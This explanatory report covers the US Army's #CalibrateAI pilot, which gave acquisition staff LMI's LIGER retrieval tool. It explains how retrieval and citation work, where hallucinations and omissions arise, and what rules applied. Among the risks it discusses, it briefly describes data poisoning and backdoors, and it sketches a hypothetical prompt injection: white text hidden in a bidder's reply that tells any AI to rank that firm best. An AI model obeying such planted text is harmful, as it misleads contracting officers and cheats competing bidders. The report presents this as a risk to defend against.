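# The US Army's generative AI pilot for its acquisition workforce

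## What did the Army announce, and when?

On 18 June 2024, Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, said that the Army would begin a generative AI pilot in July for the staff who buy its weapons, supplies and services. She was speaking at a technology summit held by the news outlet Defense One in Arlington, Virginia. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or computer code in reply to a request. Swanson's office is part of the office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, or ASA(ALT), which oversees Army buying and ran the pilot.

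Swanson wanted to learn whether the technology could make work such as contract writing and data analysis more efficient, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. She expected "a huge return on investment" in contracts and policy, where the work is laborious and automation could ease the staff's workload. She also hoped to find other industry tools that the Army might use, including tools for its vehicles and weapon systems, according to *Army teases pilot generative AI program to start in July* (Breaking Defense, 2024). "Might [AI] one day be able to write a contract? We hope so," she said. But she did not expect staff to write contracts with it "out of the gate", and said the Army first had to test it and make sure people were comfortable with it.

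Three offices within ASA(ALT) led the project: Swanson's own, the procurement office, and the office for strategy and acquisition reform, which worked on policy. Swanson did not name the supplier but stressed that the tool would not be ChatGPT. The pilot was meant to take the Army from a 100-day review of AI risks into a 16-month phase of practical AI use, and the Army planned to use that phase's findings in its fiscal 2026 budget.

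The Air Force and Space Force had unveiled an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, the week before, and the Navy had introduced a conversational program called Amelia in 2023 to help sailors with technical problems. Swanson said the Army was also moving quickly, but she was worried about the government's data and the serious consequences of bad information, according to Jerry Markon of the trade publication MeriTalk.

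### The launch and its date

The Army launched the pilot on 18 October 2024 under the name #CalibrateAI, and accounts that date its announcement to July 2026 are mistaken.

The pilot launched about three months after its July 2024 target, and the Army issued two versions of the announcement. The first, *Army launches pilot program to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (U.S. Army, 2024), went out on Tuesday 15 October, and Edwards (2024) reported it the next day in *Army Unveils Generative AI Pilot Program*. The version on the Army's website, *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (U.S. Army, 2024), is dated Friday 18 October. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Experiments With AI to Ease Tedious Acquisition Tasks* (2024) also dates the Army's statement to that Friday. The official date, and the one to use, is 18 October.

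The two texts describe the pilot differently. On 15 October the Army named the tool as LIGER, a product of the consulting firm LMI, and gave "drafting contracts and policies" as examples of the repetitive work it might simplify. The text released three days later omitted the product's name and those examples. It introduced the name #CalibrateAI, said that an industry partner was supplying the tool at no cost, and added the aim of informing a wider comparison of generative AI tools under the Army's chief information officer. Contract drafting had been prominent in Swanson's remarks in June, but its omission here does not prove that the Army stopped participants from drafting contracts with the tool. The aims in the final release put more weight on finding, sorting and checking information, with new text as one product among several.

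#CalibrateAI had a short independent life. By 19 November 2024 it had joined Project Athena, the chief information officer's comparison, as Swanson (2024) wrote in *#CalibrateAI/Project Athena Update*.

News about AI and Army buying did appear in July 2026, but none of it announced this pilot or a second one like it. On 13 July, *Army Contracting Command Exec Director Highlights Efforts to Accelerate Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Army Contracting Command (ACC), which awards and manages most Army contracts, was developing a "smart contracting tool". On 29 July, *IDS Launches CCaR AI for Army Acquisition Teams* (Edwards, 2026) described a commercial launch by Integrated Data Services, which added generative AI to a budgeting and requirements platform that Army teams already used. The nearest match was on 5 August, when *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (Urbaniak,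 2026) reported that ACC was piloting Army MAX, a platform for buying services. Army MAX is a separate tool from a different part of the Army, and it came nearly two years after #CalibrateAI launched. The wrong date may have come from a June 2024 promise to start in "July", which news headlines repeated without a year, but that is a guess.

### The acquisition workforce

The pilot was for the Army's acquisition workforce, the civilian and military staff who define, buy and manage what the Army uses. They include engineers who work out what a new radio must do, testers who check whether it does, and logisticians who plan its spare parts. Congress made acquisition a distinct career in 1990 with the Defense Acquisition Workforce Improvement Act, which set standards for education, training and certification, according to the U.S. Army's *History of the Army Acquisition Workforce and its Ongoing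 Transformation*.

The workforce count closest in time to the pilot is from 17 April 2025, six months after the launch. *Future-Proofing the Army Acquisition Workforce* (Richardson, 2025) gives a total of 33,187 people, of whom 31,514 (95%) were civilians. Their average age was 46, and they averaged 13 years of acquisition experience. About 89% held at least a bachelor's degree, and 15% of the workforce were civilians who could already retire. A year later, after a round of departures and reorganisation, the total had fallen to 28,923, according to *Transformation and Readiness of the Army Acquisition Workforce* (Richardson, 2026).

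| Functional area | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical management | 12,530 | 10,898 |
| Contracting | 9,371 | 8,151 |
| Life cycle logistics | 4,473 | 3,847 |
| Program management | 3,658 | 3,268 |
| Test and evaluation | 2,100 | 1,847 |
| Business: financial management | 798 | 629 |
| Business: cost estimating | 250 | 220 |
| Total workforce | 33,187 | 28,923 |

(The areas add up to slightly less than the totals in both years.)

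Contracting staff, who turn requirements into legal agreements, make up 28% of the Army's acquisition workforce. *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* (McCreary and Stock, 2026) refers to them as "8,000-plus contracting professionals". A tool for the whole acquisition workforce has to serve about 29,000 people, most of whom never draft a contract. They work in more than 20 commands around the world (Marino, *Acquisition Leaders Highlight Workforce Transformation at NPS Symposium*, 2026). They are also part of the Defense Department's acquisition workforce, which had nearly 166,000 people in March 2026 (U.S. Army, *Honoring Army Acquisition Innovation And Impact*, 2026).

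### How the Army buys something

The number of purchases is large, and many of them are small. The Mission and Installation Contracting Command, one of the organisations under ACC, awarded 21,450 contracts worth $6.8 billion in fiscal 2026, an average of about $317,000 each, according to *US Army acquisition command awards contracts worth $6.8B in 2026* (Stassis, 2026). Each award has its own file, and a small purchase can need many of the same kinds of document as a large one.

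Suppose a brigade needs a company to maintain its generators for a year. Someone in the brigade, which contracting staff call the "requiring activity", first has to decide how many generators need service, how often, and how long the unit can manage without one. This depends more on knowing the equipment and the mission than on documents.

The next step is market research, in which staff look for companies that can do the work and learn their usual terms. They may publish a request for information, which asks companies to describe what they could offer but doesn't commit the Army to anything. Someone then reads the replies and writes up the findings in a market research report.

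The brigade and its contracting office now assemble the acquisition requirement package, the documents that describe what the Army is buying and show that the purchase meets the rules. For a service such as generator maintenance, the central document is a performance work statement, which sets out the results the contractor must achieve. If the Army wants to limit competition, for example because only one firm holds the technical data, the package also needs a written justification that officials must approve. Bennet reports that ACC found 109 separate justifications for purchases of Oracle software by different Army organisations.

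Patrick Colleran, director of acquisition management at PEO Enterprise, the Army office for business software, described preparing the package as the most resource-intensive activity before an award, according to the trade site Executive Gov. A package can run to hundreds of pages, which have to stay consistent with each other as technical details and regulations change. If one document calls for monthly service and another for quarterly, the Army publishes an unclear request, bidders send in questions, and a losing bidder may have grounds for a formal challenge, known as a bid protest.

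The contracting officer, who has the legal authority to commit the government, uses the package to prepare a solicitation, the public invitation to bid. It combines the work statement with instructions to bidders, the criteria for judging bids and the contract clauses that regulations require for that kind of purchase. The contracting office posts it on SAM.gov, the federal website for contract opportunities. According to Urbaniak, units and contracting offices have often sent papers back and forth before this point, with staff typing the same data into systems that do not connect.

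Companies then send proposals, and source selection begins. Evaluators compare each proposal with the solicitation and record its strengths and weaknesses, and an official uses their findings to choose the winner. In the U.S. Army's *Accelerating the Edge*, ACC staff describe this comparison when discussing a newer AI tool. The work involves a lot of reading, but it ends in a judgement that an official must answer for and a losing bidder can contest.

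The contracting officer awards the contract by signing it, and administration then lasts as long as the contract runs. A contracting officer's representative checks that the generators are serviced and writes inspection reports. The contracting office handles changes and payments, and staff write an assessment of the contractor's performance that later buyers can consult.

Reading and writing text therefore make up most of the work in market research, the requirement package and the solicitation, and a large part of it in source selection and administration. An article on DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service, lists statements of work, justifications for limited competition and the selection of clauses among the tasks for AI. According to the article, the goal is for AI to produce a 70–90% finished product, which a contracting or acquisition professional then questions and completes.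 This approach seems better suited to the earlier documents, because a human expert can correct a weak draft of a market research report before anyone outside the Army sees it, whereas an error in an evaluation can decide who gets the contract. Drafting tools also cannot determine how many generators the brigade needs or inspect them.

### Language models and protected information

The Army planned to use a tool built on a large language model, an AI system that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. The model answers a request piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This works well for summarising a report or turning notes into a formal paragraph. It also suits acquisition documents, which follow set forms and repeat much standard language.

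A likely continuation can be false. Specialists call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false or has no basis in the model's sources. In a contracting office, this could be a clause number that does not exist or a delivery date that appears nowhere in the requirement. Such errors are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the rest of the text. Nine days after Swanson's announcement, the Army's chief information officer called for a "robust review process" to accompany these tools, in the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024).

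Swanson's main answer to the problem was that the tool would cite the document a statement came from, so that the user could check it. Citations make checking quicker, but someone still has to open the document and read the passage. According to the October release, the pilot would also work on identifying and flagging hallucinations.

She also said in June that the model would learn from the Army's own data, unlike ChatGPT. The official launch text in October instead describes an off-the-shelf tool with which staff could "query curated document sets". Training changes the model itself, whereas a tool like this leaves the model unchanged and gives it chosen documents when a user asks a question. The October description is the safer guide to what staff received because it is more specific and came when the Army had a product.

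Much of what acquisition staff handle is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government is required to protect. It can include a company's confidential prices and technical details of military equipment. Staff cannot paste CUI into a public chatbot because it would leave the government's control. A tool that could not accept CUI would be of little use for real purchases, since staff would have to remove the details they needed help with.

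The Defense Department grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers the more sensitive controlled unclassified information (CUI), and Breaking Defense describes it as the highest authorisation level for storing and processing CUI. Secret material needs a different system. When the Army later opened a generative AI service to the whole force, it put the version for CUI in an IL5 cloud and planned a separate deployment on SIPRNET, a classified network, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*.

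#CalibrateAI ran at IL5, so participants could work with real acquisition documents that contained CUI. The tool also had adjustable access controls, which let the Army limit sensitive material to people with a "need to know". An IL5 grade concerns where the data sits and who can reach it. It has no bearing on whether the model's answers are right, and a hallucination in a secure cloud is as false as one anywhere else.

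## How did the pilot's AI tool work?

#CalibrateAI gave acquisition staff a commercial product that searched chosen collections of documents and used a language model to write answers from the passages it found. The product was LIGER, which stands for "LMI Instruction-tuned GEnerative Resource", according to LMI's *LIGER™*. LMI built it to help analysts "spend less time reading policy and hunting for information".

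### What LIGER did

LIGER was the software around a language model, which LMI could choose to suit the customer's computers. By 2024 the firm had run it on closed networks and on a single laptop with no internet access. It took in PDF, Word and PowerPoint files, which cover much of what a contracting office writes and receives. The Army did not name the model inside #CalibrateAI in either of its October releases. This omission matters because the quality of the answers depends on the model as well as the search software.

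Users worked with collections, which are sets of documents that a team puts together for a purpose. They could question a collection, summarise text and draw one answer from several documents, according to LMI's *LIGER™ Generative AI Platform*, a product page with prices for early 2025. LMI's *Unlocking the Potential of GenAI for Streamlined Federal Contracting* suggests filling collections with material such as local office policies and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases. Staff type their questions into a chat, where each question builds on the one before. LMI also suggests using such a tool to fill in a written justification from the office's past purchases and a template that the contracting officer picks. Staff found other uses too, such as starting a prompt in #CalibrateAI that was then used in Microsoft Designer to make the illustration on Swanson's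 November 2024 update.

A shared collection needs limits on who can see what. In LMI's example, everyone may read policies, but only the team working on a purchase may read the companies' proposals for it. These limits have to cover answers as well as files, because an answer can reveal a company's price to someone who never opened the proposal. The usual safeguard is to search only the documents the user has permission to open. The Army did not describe how #CalibrateAI's "need to know" controls worked.

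An Army spokesperson told Luckenbaugh for *Army, Pentagon Explore AI's Potential to Transform Acquisition* (2025) that the tool would provide citations and "indicate when an answer may be a hallucination", but did not explain how it would detect possible hallucinations.

Much of this description seems to come from LMI, the tool's seller. The Army's phrase about access controls matches LMI's product page word for word, and its sentence on data analytics and machine learning is nearly the same as one in LMI's launch announcement for LIGER, so the Army's releases are weak confirmation of LMI's claims. LMI also weakened its claims about accuracy, from listing the ability to "eliminate hallucinations" among LIGER's primary functions in 2024 to promising "minimal hallucinations" by early 2025.

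LMI has since turned LIGER into a broader product. LMI's *Unlock smarter outcomes with mission-ready AI* describes AI agents that plan and carry out work across an agency's systems, so its current marketing is a poor guide to the tool Army staff had in 2024.

### Two versions of the announcement

The Army's two October texts describe the technology in nearly the same way, but the second does not name LIGER or mention contract drafting, and it adds that the tool was free. Swanson's quotation also changed. On 15 October she aimed to streamline acquisition "by utilizing LIGER". Three days later she spoke of off-the-shelf tools and "cross-service authority-to-operate reciprocity", which means that one military service accepts a security approval another has already granted. The second text also leaves out the aim of helping participants share insights and good practice.

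The tool stayed the same. Executive Gov had reported LIGER's name from the first text. AFCEA, a military electronics association, named LMI as the developer in its report on the second text, *Army Launches Generative AI Pilot for Acquisition*. On 24 October, Miniear (2024) announced on LMI's behalf that LIGER was part of #CalibrateAI, in *LMI to Deliver Groundbreaking AI Solution, LIGER™, to the U.S. Army*. Miniear called the arrangement a contract award, though a contract award can still be free of charge.

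LIGER could still draft documents. LMI's launch announcement lists "market research or contract writing" for a Defense Department customer among LIGER's existing uses. The Army gave no reason in the release for removing the brand name and the mention of contract drafting. It may have removed the name because the second text also announced a comparison with other tools, and it may have removed contract drafting to keep expectations modest.

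### From a question to a cited answer

LMI's tool, LIGER, used retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software first finds text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's prompt, so that the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training, according to Case Western Reserve University's *LLMs and GenAI in Digital Scholarship*. LMI also wrote prompts, examples and search strategies that specified what the model should produce and where it should look. LMI's product descriptions outline this design but do not cover the finer settings, so the steps that follow are those of a typical system.

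When someone adds documents to a collection, the software splits each one into passages, often of a fixed length. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 512 tokens, which is roughly 400 words, since a token is a word or part of one. A fixed-length passage ends wherever it reaches the limit, so a table can end up in one passage and its heading in another. Many systems reduce this problem by making neighbouring passages overlap a little.

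A second, usually smaller model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they share few words. For example, "Repair within two days" and "48-hour restoration of service" would get similar lists, and a passage about invoices would get a very different one. The software stores the lists in an index.

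When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into numbers too, and the software scores the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. Suppose, to keep the example small, that each list has only two numbers. The question is (0.6, 0.8), passage A is (0.8, 0.6) and passage B is (1, 0). A common score multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results:

- Passage A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
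- Passage B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

Passage A ranks first. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The software keeps only the highest-scoring passages, up to a limit, called *k*, that engineers usually set in advance.

The software then numbers those passages and puts them in a prompt with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, and the same prompt instructs it to cite the passages. *VeriCite* (2025) includes an example in which the model must cite at least one passage in each sentence. The software can then turn each passage number into a link to the document.

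Software usually needs a further check to produce warnings. A model can compare each sentence of the answer with the passage it cites, and the software can flag any that lack support. LMI does not say in its product descriptions whether LIGER produced its warnings this way.

This approach suits questions whose answer is in one place. For example, an officer might ask at what value a purchase needs a market research report. The threshold is $250,000, according to Novak (2026) in *Decision Intelligence*. The search is likely to find the one or two passages that contain the rule, and the officer can open the source to check the answer.

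### Army data without training

The Army may not have promised in June to train a model on its own data. "Trained" was the reporters' word in both Breaking Defense and Federal Times' *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce* (2024). Swanson, as quoted in Breaking Defense, said less specifically that "We're going to treat it with our own data" and "we can put our CUI data in". Both quotes are also consistent with a tool that searches Army documents.

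LMI's 2024 product description also rules out training on government data, to prevent leaks. If Swanson already had LIGER in mind in June, "trained" was wrong from the start. But she had not named a supplier, so the plan may have changed over the summer. The words "instruction-tuned" in LIGER's name do not show whether it was trained on Army documents, because instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to follow requests, does not require them.

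When a rule changes, a contracting office's staff replace the old regulation in the collection, and the next answer can draw on the new text. A model trained on the old regulation would need more training and might still repeat the old rule. Training also blends documents inside the model, so there is no particular page to cite and no reliable way to keep one company's prices from a user who should not see them.

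Training could have helped the model handle Army language better. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, expected an Army-specific model to be much better at recognising Army acronyms, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. But Doyle's team did not train models either and instead ran published ones from companies such as Meta and Google.

The Army tried to supply the missing language through documents. By November 2024, Project Athena had assigned Army staff to gather prompts and build document collections to "ground answers in Army language, facts, and referenced documents", as Swanson put it. The collections were for all the tools in the comparison. They need to be kept current, because a superseded policy left in a collection can produce an answer that is outdated but correctly cited.

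### Forty replies to one request

The Army spokesperson gave Luckenbaugh one example of the pilot's tasks, collecting and summarising companies' replies to a request for information. The tool would help staff consider the replies by "quickly identifying differences and trends". LMI advertises LIGER for the same job. Novak says acquisition teams routinely read 50 to 100 replies or more.

For example, 40 companies might reply to the brigade that needs a company to maintain its generators. Each reply runs to about 2,000 words, so the software splits it into five passages, making 200 in total. The contracting officer asks how fast the companies can repair a failed generator and what obstacles they foresee. The system has a limit of 20 passages, so at least half the companies will be left out. Some companies will supply two passages, so the 20 might come from only 14 companies. The model then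 writes a tidy page with a citation after every sentence, even though it received no text from the other 26 companies.

According to the summary, Company 7 keeps spare engines near the base, and the citation is to page 2 of the company's reply. The officer opens page 2, finds nothing about spare engines, and knows within about a minute that the cited page does not support the claim. The claim could still be true, so the officer would have to look through the rest of the reply. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations do not support it. The fixed collection also helps. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a system that retrieves only from known documents cannot invent a web address for a source.

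But the officer has to open page 2, and an answer with many citations may make that seem unnecessary. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that people find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it.

The detail about spare engines may have come from the model's training data, for instance from Company 7's advertising. A model can state something it learned in training and then cite a passage that seems to support it. When the passage does support the statement, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) classes the citation as correct but unfaithful, because the model did not use the passage to reach its answer. This does little harm to an officer who only wants to know whether Company 7's reply contains the claim, but it means that citations do not reliably show how the tool reached its answer, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026)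 also notes.

The summary's error about Company 12 is harder to spot. In its reply, the company promises to restore power within 24 hours, but the next paragraph limits that promise to repairs for which the Army supplies the parts. The summary lists Company 12 among the firms that can repair a generator within 24 hours. The citation leads to the right page, and "24 hours" appears there, so an officer making a quick check would accept the claim and miss the condition unless they read on.

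The model may have misread the reply, or it may never have received the second paragraph. If the software split the reply between the two paragraphs, the condition is in a separate passage, which may not have been among the top 20. An officer who reads only the cited passage will then miss the condition too. In *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the researchers used an overlap of 10 characters between passages, where 100 to 200 is typical, and thought this had probably caused problems at the boundaries. A model can also cite the correct source and still give a wrong answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that this happened in 6.2% of examples in tests of a small model that had learned to cite documents from memory.

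Company 31 is one of the 26 companies whose replies never reached the model. It warned that the generators' manufacturer does not release its repair manuals, so only authorised dealers can do some of the work. That limits competition and could change the whole purchase. The company's passages scored just below the cut-off because they discussed technical data and licences, while the officer had asked about speed and obstacles. Every sentence in the summary may be true and every citation sound, but no citation leads the officer to Company 31. A hallucination warning would not catch this omission if it works by checking the sentences in the answer.

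The limit on passages makes this kind of error likely. A question that needs more than *k* sources "cannot be fully addressed", according to *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025). One example in the paper is a request to find the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, which requires every CV. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* that later steps cannot repair what the search has missed. When they asked a standard system how many papers in a collection applied to the legal domain, it missed a relevant passage because the wording was too different from the question. In their smaller test collection, standard retrieval found about 4% of the relevant passages, while a method that searched repeatedly, widening and narrowing its filters, found 62%.

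If some replies are lost, the "trends" the spokesperson mentioned are less likely to be missed than the "differences", because a trend appears in many replies and a difference may appear in only one.

A system can avoid the cut-off by processing every reply. It can summarise each reply separately and then combine the 40 summaries, as the researchers on financial news also tried, or it can give the model all 40 replies at once, if the model can take in about 80,000 words. Either way, the model receives Company 31's warning but may still omit it from the summary. In its product descriptions, LMI promises summaries of companies' replies but doesn't specify which method LIGER used, so the Company 31 example shows a risk of the general design, not a known fault of the pilot.

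To find an omission, the officer has to read the replies and check whether the summary covers them. A table with one row per company makes this easier, because a missing answer leaves an empty cell. Novak describes a Defense Department program office that received 75 replies and used an AI tool to arrange them in sortable tables, with citations to each company's submission. Staff then checked the results. An empty cell can mean that the company didn't address the question or that the tool missed its answer, so someone has to open the reply to find out.

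Researchers are also trying to detect omissions automatically. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a method that replaces one fact in the source with several alternatives and measures how strongly the summary depends on it. The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered the fact and the other left it out. It scored 0.76 to 0.83 at telling them apart, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.64. But someone has to choose the fact to test, and an officer would know to test for Company 31's warning only after reading the reply.

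## What rules and risk checks applied to the pilot?

Two sets of rules applied to the people who used #CalibrateAI. ASA(ALT) wrote a generative AI policy for its own staff, and the Army's chief information officer issued guidance for the whole service. Both required a person to check what the tool produced. The Army relied on a security approval from elsewhere in the Defense Department. It was still developing a system for rating the risks of AI when the pilot began.

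### The 100-day and 500-day plans

In March 2024 ASA(ALT) began a 100-day plan to find out how the Army could adopt commercial AI without taking on too much risk. The plan had three short phases, or "sprints", and five areas of focus, according to AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Young Bang, the office's principal deputy, did not expect the Army to build better models than industry, so the Army needed a way to judge software that others had developed, often with data the Army had never seen.

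Breaking Defense reported that the 100-day plan ended on 30 June, while MeriTalk reported that it ended in August, when officials described the results at a conference in Augusta, Georgia. A 500-day plan followed. If it started on 1 July 2024, it would have run until mid-November 2025. #CalibrateAI was part of this second plan, but much of the rest had little to do with office work. The second plan's results were to feed into Project Linchpin, the Army's programme for putting AI into weapons and sensors, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*.

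The Army gave hashtags to three other initiatives in the same effort:

- #DefendAI was a scheme for checking and protecting commercial AI, with stronger safeguards for more sensitive systems. Officials presented it in May 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024).
- #BreakAI dealt with testing, and especially with how to test a system whose behaviour its testers cannot predict.
- #CounterAI was about protecting the Army's AI from attack and countering an adversary's AI. The Army announced it together with #BreakAI in August, as Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) reported.

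A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one good answer in a test doesn't guarantee the next. This is the problem behind #BreakAI, and it also affects a tool for contracting staff. The Army included no test results for LIGER in its launch announcements.

### The risks the Army named

During the 100 days, the Army reviewed its spending on AI research and found that testing and security were the two biggest gaps holding back wider use, according to C4ISRNET. It also identified 32 risks and 66 mitigations, which are measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful. In August, Bang put the numbers at about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls.

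The Army does not seem to have published the full list of risks. On 31 July 2024 it asked companies to comment on its draft framework and point out gaps, so they may have seen more of the list than the public did. *The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) named several of the risks and, for more detail, referred readers to two websites, one of which requires a military ID card.

One risk was data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or uses. Swanson gave the example of a coffee company that tampers with map data so that drivers go to its shop instead of a closer rival's. Swanson also mentioned model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model, and hidden "backdoors" that let an attacker control a system later. Another concern was that modern models are "black boxes", meaning that even experts struggle to trace how they reach an answer.

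An acquisition office could face a modest form of data poisoning. For example, a company could hide a line of white text in its reply to a request for information, instructing any AI system to describe the firm as the strongest candidate. A person reading the page would not see the line, but the software would pass it to the model with the rest of the text. An IL5 cloud would not prevent this, because the Army itself would have uploaded the file.

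Under #DefendAI, the Army planned to match safeguards to the harm a failure could cause. In the May version, weapons and battlefield systems were high risk and needed tailored protection. Business systems, such as accounting software, were medium risk and could share standard safeguards. Systems that were isolated or served only Defense Department staff were low risk and might need only a "light touch". #CalibrateAI could have been rated medium risk as a business system or low risk as an internal one, but officials did not say publicly which rating it had, if any.

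The framework was still changing. The May diagram was an upside-down pyramid with the riskiest systems at the top, but in August Bang said the top was where the Army could accept the most risk. In December, when #CalibrateAI had been running for nearly two months, Swanson wrote that the office was still building the framework as a toolkit for programme managers to assess their own systems. The 66 mitigations may have influenced how the Army set up the pilot, but there is no public record of which ones it used.

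Bang had wanted companies to supply an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into their algorithms. Industry objected that this could be a heavy burden, so Bang dropped the idea in favour of improving the Army's own testing.

### What users had to do

Swanson described ASA(ALT)'s own rules as a "fact-finding generative AI policy". The text does not appear to be public. Its only known requirement is a human in the loop, meaning a person must review the tool's output before anyone uses it. Swanson explained the rule by saying, "We don't know what we're getting right now." Swanson also wanted human oversight because of bias, which the Army did not expect to remove completely.

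It is unclear how thorough the review had to be. An Army spokesperson told Luckenbaugh that citations would let the "humans in the loop" validate information "as needed", which seems to let users decide how much to check. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer, set a higher standard in the Army's guidance of 27 June 2024, which was that users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

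Garciga also said that users are not "inherently responsible" for what a tool generates, but they are responsible for their own inputs, for accepting an output, and for any product or decision that relies on it. For example, the officer buying generator maintenance might paste the tool's summary of 40 companies' replies into a market research report. If the summary leaves out a condition on Company 12's promise to restore power within 24 hours, the officer is responsible for the report even though the tool made the error.

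The officer should also label the report as partly AI-generated, even if the tool wrote only one paragraph. Whether to cite the tool is a matter of judgement. Users should expect no privacy in what they type.

The guidance also covered developers and commands, which are the Army's larger organisations. Developers should make it obvious which systems use generative AI and let users reject an output. They should test tools in a controlled environment and use existing models where practical. Commands should register their AI investments and weigh benefits against risks. Garciga discouraged them from banning generative AI. A command that wanted to use government data to create or retrain a model on a commercial network first needed the chief information officer's approval. It had to submit a plan for the data and a description of the security measures.

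Most of these duties say what people "should" do, so they are weaker than orders, although existing security rules still bind everyone. The pilot's human-in-the-loop rule was firmer, as officials described it. As far as is publicly known, neither document required anyone to record how often the checks found errors. Such records would have helped the Army judge whether human review worked. Later evidence on accuracy addresses that question more directly.

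### What has changed since

Garciga's guidance remains in effect until the Army replaces or withdraws it, and his office is supposed to review it by 1 October each year. No replacement seems to have appeared, but the Army and the Defense Department have added other rules. In December 2024 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a toolkit for applying a new memo on generative AI risks (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

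Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) reported that by July 2025 Garciga had also signed an Army policy on AI, records and freedom of information requests. Staff who use AI still have to keep official records and release them when the law requires it. This may matter more to a contracting office than the labelling rule, since the office's files have to show how it spent public money.

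By contrast, the Marine Corps replaced its earlier order when it adopted GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's shared AI platform, in *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*. Army staff can now use more tools for protected information than they could in 2024. On 31 August 2026, the Defense Department added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil for work with controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to Oliverio's *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

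### Accepting another service's security approval

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to formally accept the security risk by granting an authority to operate. This decision is based on tests and paperwork that take time and money, and a company that sells the same product to the Army and the Air Force might have to complete them twice. With reciprocity, both services can rely on the same tests and paperwork.

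On 2 May 2024 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, told officials to reuse each other's tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". If two officials cannot agree, they take the dispute to their own organisations' chief information officers and then to the department's, according to the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024).

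The Army's plan for authorizing the pilot seems to have changed over the summer. In June, Breaking Defense reported that the pilot would have its own authority to operate. In October, Swanson said that it was using "cross-service" reciprocity granted by the department's chief information officer. This probably saved the Army a round of testing. The Army did not name the service whose approval it was reusing.

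Reciprocity does not require the Army to accept every tool another service runs. In April 2025 Garciga decided to cut off Army access to NIPRGPT, the Air Force's experimental chatbot, and to other early government tools. Garciga praised them as training but was not comfortable with how securely they handled personal information and, "in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data".

### Why bids need stricter handling

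Permission to put CUI in a system does not determine who may see a particular document. The government divides CUI into "Basic", which has one common set of handling rules, and "Specified", which has additional rules set by a law or regulation. Some source selection information is Specified, and staff mark it CUI//SP-SSEL, according to the National Archives' *CUI Category* register. The federal definition of source selection information covers ten kinds of material, including proposed prices, evaluation plans and the rankings of bidders.

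These documents need more care because a leak can determine who wins. A company that learns a rival's price before the award can undercut it, and one that sees the evaluators' notes can fix the weaknesses in its own proposal. Deleting the leaked file does not make the competition fair again. The National Archives lists a federal statute that penalizes misuse of such information.

Federal rules require staff who are unsure whether something is source selection information to consult agency officials, according to SamSearch's summary, *FAR 3.104-4 Disclosure, protection, and marking of contractor bid or proposal information*. *Chapter 4 Documentation Requirements*, part of the Army's source selection guidance, describes a separate Army system for source selection documents, called ASSIST, which contracting officers can choose to use.

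The Army spokesperson described only one task for #CalibrateAI, which was summarising replies to a request for information. That step takes place before companies submit bids. The Army did not say whether participants could also load proposals into the tool. If they could, the access limits would have had to cover the supplier's staff as well as other users.

### A free tool from an Army supplier

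The U.S. Army said the tool was free, but LMI announced a contract for "technical services and products", so the Army may have paid for support and received only the software free. Neither party explained the terms in its announcement. DefenseScoop's *Army kicks off generative AI pilot to tackle drudge work, hallucinations* (2024) called LMI a non-profit and Luckenbaugh called it a management consulting firm, but either way LMI was selling LIGER to federal agencies.

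The Antideficiency Act, which stops federal agencies from spending money that Congress has not approved, also restricts their acceptance of free work, or "voluntary services", because a supposed volunteer might later demand payment. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), exempted "gratuitous services" in 1947 if the supplier waives payment in writing and in advance. A contract with a price of zero could serve as that waiver if both sides signed it before the work began.

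A trial can also run under a cooperative research and development agreement, which is how US Special Operations Command used LIGER, according to LMI. Such an agreement lets a government laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory cannot pay the company.

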